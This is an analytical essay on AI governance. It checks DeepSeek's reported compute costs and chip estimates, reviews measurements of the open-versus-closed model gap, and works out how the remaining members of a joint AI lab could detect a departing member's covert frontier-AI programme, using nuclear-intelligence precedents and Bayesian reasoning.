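DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 caused most of the excitement. The company had multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours it used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls of October 2022.

Outsiders could check whether these numbers were plausible. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active parameter (a number in the model that takes part in processing a given piece of text) and each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek stated 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

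6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining, that comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a believable speed for this hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's reported figure. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the cost. Anyone can download the model, so DeepSeek could not easily have lied about its size, though it could in theory have invented a consistent set of figures.

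Outsiders knew about DeepSeek's training run because the company told them. It was about a thirtieth the size of a run of 10²⁶ operations. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would have drawn about 2.9 megawatts, too little for a satellite to pick out.

Outsiders knew much less about DeepSeek's other chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer and kept them at more than one location. DeepSeek had boasted in its job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips, which makes the estimate less surprising.

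| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Chip time to turn V3 into R1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| $5.6 million | Chip time to train V3 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| $944 million | Running the company's clusters | Patel and colleagues |
| $1.6 billion | Servers | Patel and colleagues |

These figures do not contradict each other. Training V3 on all 50,000 chips, at the speed of an H800, would have taken 56 hours. DeepSeek needed the remaining capacity for experiments, serving users and High-Flyer's trading. *DeepSeek*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also points to hundreds of earlier experiments and calls it unfair to compare $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American companies need.

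### One estimate, repeated

Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, told CNBC that he suspected DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not admit to because of export controls. Elon Musk replied, "Obviously." Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* found no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled H100s. A reply to the November 2024 forum post had already attributed the 50,000 figure to somebody at SemiAnalysis. In January, SemiAnalysis explained that 50,000 Hopper chips are not 50,000 H100s, and put the number of H100s at about 10,000.

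On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which calls the company a "profound threat" to national security. The report says DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, but the committee took that number from SemiAnalysis, adding the 10,000 older A100s to the 50,000 Hoppers. SemiAnalysis and the committee were therefore giving the same estimate, and Wang may have been too, so someone who read all three could have wrongly thought that three independent sources agreed.

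The committee had better evidence for another charge. It judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had breached American companies' terms of service through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in making this accusation, but it could also see how customers used its models, which outsiders could not have learned from satellites or customs records.

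The committee's publicity left out some of its caution. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), the majority's press release, says the model "was trained using" unlawfully obtained material. *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), the Democrats' release, kept the word "likely". The unclassified wording on North Korea's bomb similarly omitted the odds in 2001.

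Later documents allow a partial check of these claims. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about records the committee had obtained from Nvidia. His letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes an internal Nvidia report that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. The quoted sentence is almost identical to one in the V3 paper's abstract, so Nvidia's staff probably copied it rather than confirming the figure independently. The records are better evidence of who knew the company. They cover 2024, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story, and show that Nvidia's engineers were helping DeepSeek train more efficiently while most Americans had never heard of it.

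Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis may have been wrong about why the first version of the R1 paper gave no figure for compute. They wrote that the omission was "not an accident", because the true figure would reveal how many chips DeepSeek had. A later version gives 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, about a nineteenth of what V3 used. If that is accurate, DeepSeek had little to hide on this point. But the figure is DeepSeek's own, and it leaves out preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

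### Was the information missing?

DeepSeek's progress was mostly public by the end of December 2024. Anyone could have read that the Chinese company had used 2,048 chips to train a model that matched GPT-4o on many tests, that it had a reasoning model close to o1-preview in mathematics, and that it planned to give that reasoning model away. The V3 paper also said that the $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so readers could have avoided the common mistake of treating it as the full cost. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was not really news to "close watchers of the space" and that they had been discussing it for months. They have a business reason to say so, but a forum thread from November 2024 supports them.

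The failure resembles the one over the Indian satellite photographs that nobody examined, except that DeepSeek's papers were free and in English. Hindsight can again make the warning look clearer than it was. Many companies publish impressive scores, and according to the forum post, Chinese companies tended to tune their models to the tests, though DeepSeek did so less than most. A sceptical investor in December therefore had some reason to wait. But the weights were available, and testing them would have cost very little compared with what investors lost in January.

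Outsiders did not know how many chips DeepSeek had in total, what it spent on experiments, or how much it had learned from American models, and they still argue about all three. These details would matter a great deal to a government trying to judge what DeepSeek could do next, but they do not explain why R1 came as a shock. American intelligence agencies have apparently published nothing about how they viewed DeepSeek before January 2025, so it is unclear what they knew.

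### Measuring the gap

Researchers have since tried to measure how far one group of developers is behind another. They usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. The basic method is to take an open model's test score and find the first closed model that did as well:

gap = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with that score

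*How far behind is open-source AI?* found that DeepSeek V3 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had come out 9.8 months earlier. Using the same method, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an October 2026 estimate by Epoch that they were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, although Epoch's general index had shown a gap of only four months in May. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or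 not, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the length that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months:

5.5 months × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

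The British government's AI Security Institute has made its own measurements in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

| Measured by | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
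| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days (Chinese), 177 days (American) |

AISI and Epoch AI got similar answers on cybersecurity with different tests, which is a good reason to trust those answers. Researchers disagree more about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap between open and closed models in January 2025, around the release of R1, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the largest gap at the release of V3, only weeks earlier. R1 was much better than V3, so the gap may have shrunk, but a measure that can go from its largest value to its smallest in a month is a poor basis for forecasts.

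Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the gap between open-source and frontier models on one index and projected that it would reach zero on that date. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had not taken the line too seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout.

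There is little evidence for judging official assessments of foreign AI progress, and nobody appears to have scored them as Miller scored the nuclear estimates. *DeepSeek Unmasked* quotes an unnamed American AI executive as saying that the American lead was "closer to three months" than the 18 months some in the industry claimed. Epoch AI's October 2025 figure was also three months, and every measurement in the table is well below 18 months. On private tests, though, the gap was about three times the executive's figure. AISI tested models that their developers had already released, which is easier than forecasting.

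### Models that outsiders have not seen

Researchers can test only models they have access to, so all these measurements cover released models only and date a capability from the model's release. They also compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because a Chinese company could keep its best model to itself.

If developers hold their models back for different lengths of time, the measured gap will be wrong. Suppose that an American company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one a month after finishing it. If the releases are three months apart, the real gap is:

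3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error, but the rest were far more than outsiders could have expected from the models they could test. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model must therefore have existed for some time before 6 October, and a ranking of developers by their released models on 5 October would have left it out.

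Outsiders learned about this model because OpenAI wanted to show what it could do. Every government with a seismometer learned of China's bomb on the day China tested it, but a state can use an AI model for years without doing anything that reveals it in the same way.

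## Detecting a programme built by a former member of a joint AI lab

Suppose seven states run a joint AI laboratory and one leaves after three years. Forty of its citizens who worked on the lab's models go home. They know which training methods succeeded and which costly experiments failed, and a few may have copies of the lab's code or even a trained model. The six remaining members would want to know whether their former partner was building its own frontier model and how soon it might have one.

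A state that had left a joint AI lab would be better placed to build its own programme than China was in 1960, when Soviet technicians went home and left plants unfinished. Its staff would already have been through the whole process of building an advanced AI system. If Jared Kaplan is right that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capability, they would already know much of what the state needs, though it would still need chips.

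### What current proposals provide for

According to a reply in the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Only some would build frontier models, while others would test models or provide computing power.

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The Élysée, the French president's office, says in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) that private partners have committed €800 million over five years and that the countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶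 operations a year. That is enough for one training run as large as those Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, with little left for experiments. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders promise open science, so a member that left might take few secrets with it, but that member's staff would have experience that nobody can get from reading papers.

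Other designs would keep more secrets. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers that would share research findings, licences and jointly developed industrial secrets, but it makes no provision for a member that leaves. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* suggests tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. These would limit what a newcomer could take away, but a founding member would presumably have seen nearly everything.

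Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a joint project led by the United States. The draft has no article on withdrawal either, but it comes closest to providing for monitoring after a member leaves. States outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to some models if they had "verifiably" not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. This rule would presumably cover former members too. But the draft does not specify who would verify compliance, and a state could use a tenth of that computation, enough to train a model like most of Anthropic's, and still qualify. The project could lower the threshold later.

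Proposals to halt or limit AI development have much more detailed exit rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state would have to give up or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s and help the others certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it tried to build such AI anyway, the others could respond with measures from sanctions to military attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice and leaves open what should happen if the other parties consider a withdrawal illegitimate.

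In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body might eventually monitor former members of a joint lab. Testing alone would not be enough, because a state with a secret model would not submit it.

### Choosing the event to warn of

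AI development has no single event like a nuclear test, so the lab's members would first have to agree on what they wanted to be warned about.

| Event | What outsiders might see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state decides to build a frontier model | A leak, a budget, a new agency | It may decide in stages, perhaps before it leaves |
| It begins a large training run | Chip orders, a data centre, heavy power use | Nobody knows how large the run has to be |
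| Its model reaches a given capability | Nothing, unless it publishes results or lets others test the model | Outsiders may not find out for years |
| It uses the model | Cyberattacks, new weapons, unexplained scientific results | The warning comes too late |

A training run seems a natural choice because it is a physical event, but an agency told to watch for "a large training run" would not know what size to look for. The strict limit that Scher and colleagues propose is 10²⁴ operations, and the figure in Forethought's draft is 10²⁷. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, 1,000 H100s could reach the lower limit in a month, while 10,000 would need about eight years to reach the higher one.

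The members care most about capability, which a joint lab can define well by using its best model on the day a member leaves as the benchmark. The remaining members could ask whether, by a given date, the former member will have trained a model that beats this one on the lab's own tests, which would ideally be private. That standard stays fixed while the rest of the field advances. The new model has to beat the old one, not just match it, because a state that had copied the lab's model could match it at once.

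The drawback is that nobody may ever learn the answer, just as nobody outside North Korea knows whether it had a bomb in 1993. The members would also need forecasts they could check sooner, such as whether the state will have 10,000 advanced chips in one place by next summer. Those forecasts would be about the means of building a model and would not answer the main question.

### Do former partners know best?

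In September 1964 the ambassador of the Soviet Union, which had helped to design China's nuclear programme, correctly said that a test could come at almost any time. In 1972 a senior Canadian official trusted an Indian colleague's word and wrongly concluded that there was no chance of a test. International inspectors knew what was happening inside the buildings at Yongbyon, but their knowledge began to go out of date once North Korea expelled them.

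These cases suggest that former partners are a good source on capability, at least for a while. The lab's managers would know which of the forty people who went home had led large training runs and which had only prepared data. An intelligence agency might need years to learn this. The difference could matter a great deal, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. They also quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. A state with five such people among the forty has a serious team, while a state with none may struggle even if it has plenty of chips.

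This knowledge would age quickly. Suppose that the lab's best model took 10²⁶ operations to train and that algorithms become six times more efficient each year, which is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. A former member that kept up with new methods could train an equally good model two years later with:

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

A thousand H100s could do that in about 80 days. Former partners who remembered that the original run had needed ten thousand chips for most of a year would be looking for a much larger data centre than the state now needed. The rate of improvement might also be much slower or faster than sixfold, which is another reason for them not to rely on what the original run required.

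Former partners have much less of an advantage in judging what the former member intends. The people they know best are scientists, who may not know what their government has decided or may have orders to hide it. A lab that feels betrayed may also exaggerate what the departing member took. The former member has also learned about its partners, including what they look for and tend to overlook.

After a country leaves the lab, scientists who worked with its researchers can still notice changes in their behaviour. In 1973 an American scientist in Bombay found that the people responsible for experimental work were absent, which was a better clue to India's 1974 test than anything senior Indian officials were saying. The lab's remaining members would probably learn more by asking former colleagues who was working where than by asking them whether their government planned to build a frontier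 model.

### What one sign is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that before looking for any evidence, analysts put the chance that the former member has a secret frontier programme at 10 per cent. They then learn that it has ordered far more cooling equipment than its companies seem to need. They think they would see such orders in 80 per cent of real programmes, but also in 30 per cent of cases where there was no programme. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

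(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23 per cent

Although most real programmes show the sign, a state that shows it has a less than one in four chance of having a programme. Among 1,000 such states, 100 would have a programme and 80 of those would show the sign, but so would 270 of the 900 states without one, so 270 of the 350 alarms would be false.

Now suppose that several of the forty researchers leave their jobs without saying where they are going, and that analysts would see this, too, in 80 per cent of real programmes and 30 per cent of innocent cases. If the second sign is independent of the first:

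(0.1 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.3²) = 0.064 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 44 per cent

Two signs are independent if, once analysts know whether there is a programme, seeing one does not make the other more or less likely. Signs reported by the same informant are not independent, because an informant who is mistaken or lying about the cooling equipment may well be wrong about the researchers too. Suppose that after reporting the equipment, the informant would report missing researchers in 90 per cent of cases where there is a programme and 70 per cent of cases where there is not. The second report then raises the probability of a programme from 23 per cent to only 28. If the second report only repeats the first, it should not raise the probability at all. People who heard several times in early 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips may have been hearing a single estimate.

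Signs from different sources can also have the same innocent cause. A new commercial data centre needs cooling equipment, a power line and generators, which may show up in satellite pictures, customs records and building permits.

The starting probability matters as much as the signs do:

| Starting probability | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 8 per cent | 18 per cent |
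| 10 per cent | 23 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 53 per cent | 75 per cent |

Two agencies could therefore agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions. Something like this may have happened over North Korea, where the Defense Intelligence Agency expected hidden plants before it found a suspicious cave. The starting figure for a former member should already take its departure into account, so analysts who then treat the departure as new evidence would be counting it twice.

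The 80 per cent figure is also generous if the state is trying to hide the programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or have very good security. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers even training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s technically feasible underwater, though only under demanding conditions. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain. One with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts of electricity, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors of roughly that scale, so a government might generate the power covertly.

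If good concealment meant that analysts saw the cooling orders in only 35 per cent of real programmes, finding the orders would raise the probability of a programme from 10 per cent to about 11, and not finding them would lower it to about 9. Looking for them would then hardly be worthwhile.

### Preparing for a member's departure

The nuclear cases suggest several precautions. Some resemble measures in published AI proposals, but those proposals are mostly for agreements to restrict AI, so applying the measures to a joint lab is an inference.

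| Precaution | Basis |
|---|---|
| A named office responsible for the question | Scher and colleagues propose a division to collect information from all parties |
| An inventory of chips at exit | Scher and colleagues go further and would remove or disable the chips |
| An inventory of staff at exit | Scher and colleagues propose monitoring where certain researchers work |
| Continued scientific contact | Scher and colleagues propose that agencies keep up relations with researchers |
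| Recorded dissent | Inference from the disputes over North Korea |
| Stated probabilities | Inference from the estimate on India of 1972 |
| A response agreed before any warning | Scher and colleagues propose deadlines and a list of permitted actions |

A named office would mainly prevent the kind of neglect that left the satellite photographs of India unexamined in 1974. It could still miss a programme, as the American agencies missed India's next tests in 1998 even though they were watching the right site. An office set up to find secret programmes may also be too quick to conclude that it has found one. The lab's secretariat would have no satellites or spies, and members that have them might not want to share what they learn.

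The inventory is probably the most useful item on the list. Even North Korea's doubtful declaration of 1992 was useful, because it gave inspectors something to check. A departing member could list its advanced chips, their locations and the companies that run them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a basic worldwide registry would need reports from as few as six companies. Those reports would help to verify the inventory. The proposal also suggests building chips that stop working without regular approval from another party, but engineers still have to develop the technology.

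An accurate list would cover only what the state had on the day it left. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for a cluster of 10,000. Scher and colleagues' group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter programmes in states outside an agreement. The European lab's members are not such a coalition, because the main companies in the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and only the Netherlands belongs to the lab.

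For staff, the equivalent is a list of who worked on what. Keeping it up to date would be intrusive, but scientists who still meet and write papers together would learn much of it anyway. Scher and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad. The former member would also gain knowledge through such contact, but this drawback would be small in a lab committed to open science.

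Recording dissent and stating probabilities would make it harder for officials to drop the doubts when they passed a forecast on, as they did with North Korea's bomb in 2001. These steps would not make the forecasts much better by themselves. Written probabilities would also let the office check its record, but only if it made enough forecasts. Dozens of small ones, about deliveries, buildings and people, would at least show whether its 70 per cent forecasts came true about 70 per cent of the time.

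The members would also have to decide in advance what they would do at a given probability. Let *C* be the harm that a response does if there is no programme, and *L* the harm that it prevents if there is one. It is worth acting when the probability is above:

C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless embargo on chips would do half as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33 per cent. In the earlier example, two independent signs would be enough to reach it, but one would not. If a needless military attack would do three times as much harm as a justified one would prevent, the threshold is 75 per cent, and two signs would fall far short. These ratios are also illustrative, but the members could debate them calmly before any of them had left.

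Scher and colleagues propose giving a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. These rules would apply only to members, so a state that had left would have no duty to admit inspectors unless it had agreed when it joined to accept inspections after leaving.

Fixed thresholds may tempt analysts to adjust their estimates. Analysts who know that 33 per cent will set off an embargo may write 30 to avoid one or 35 to get one. Using the thresholds to guide discussion, with no automatic penalties, would reduce the temptation.

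### Objections and the limits of the nuclear comparison

A departing state could copy the lab's best model in an afternoon, and no satellite would detect it. This is the most serious difference from nuclear weapons, because a stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. No warning system can deal with this, so the lab would have to prevent the copying. Forethought suggests encrypting each model and giving every founding member one part of it, so that unlocking it would take two-thirds of them. With nine founders, a state that left alone would need help from five others. Forethought says this may not be technically feasible.

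A copied model would also fall behind. The state would need chips for experiments to improve it, and more chips to run many copies at once. But the copy might already be dangerous enough, or good enough at research to speed up work on its successor.

Nuclear programmes also leave more time for warning. North Korea tested a bomb more than three years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a state that already had a data centre the size of Huawei's at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around that long. The sites Epoch AI tracks typically take one to 3.6 years, but a government planning for the worst should assume four months. Finke's notice period is meant to let a departing state keep up with a rival outside the agreement, but the remaining members would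 want a longer one. Whatever its length, they would have to complete the inventory before the state left and then revise their forecasts about once a month, because annual estimates, like the American ones on China, would be too infrequent to be useful.

Because of commercial AI, large data centres have innocent explanations far more often than reactors did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, and there must be many more by now. A government could borrow a company's chips for a few weeks and leave no trace that an outsider would recognise. An inventory would help detect new clusters but not this kind of borrowing.

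People are the best remaining source of warning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking restrictions on research, including some for finding covert projects, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that spies, leaks and interviews could be in use within a year. Scher and colleagues propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Unlike the engineers at Pokhran, researchers who had spent years at a joint lab would know whom to contact.

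A country that leaves a research partnership and builds its own AI may also not have broken any promise. Many governments, by contrast, regarded North Korea's bomb as a breach of its obligations, and the United Nations still does not recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Finke notes. Even with excellent warning of an AI programme, the remaining partners could therefore lack agreed grounds for acting.

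Finally, states may refuse to join a lab that would watch them after they left. Finke argues that governments prefer agreements with a plausible way out, especially in a field where their view of the risks may change quickly, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. This objection seems to rule out applying the exit terms of Scher and colleagues to the European lab, because its members are joining to become less dependent on foreign AI and would hardly promise to give up their chips if they left.

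It is weaker against an inventory at exit and a few years of agreed visits. Each member would accept these in return for the same assurance about the other six. States that saw AI as a grave danger would probably accept more, as many did when they let nuclear inspectors in. Some might still stay out, and the lab would then have to choose between having more members and knowing more about those that leave. That choice would be easier before the first member joins, because a state already thinking of leaving has good reason to vote against new exit rules.
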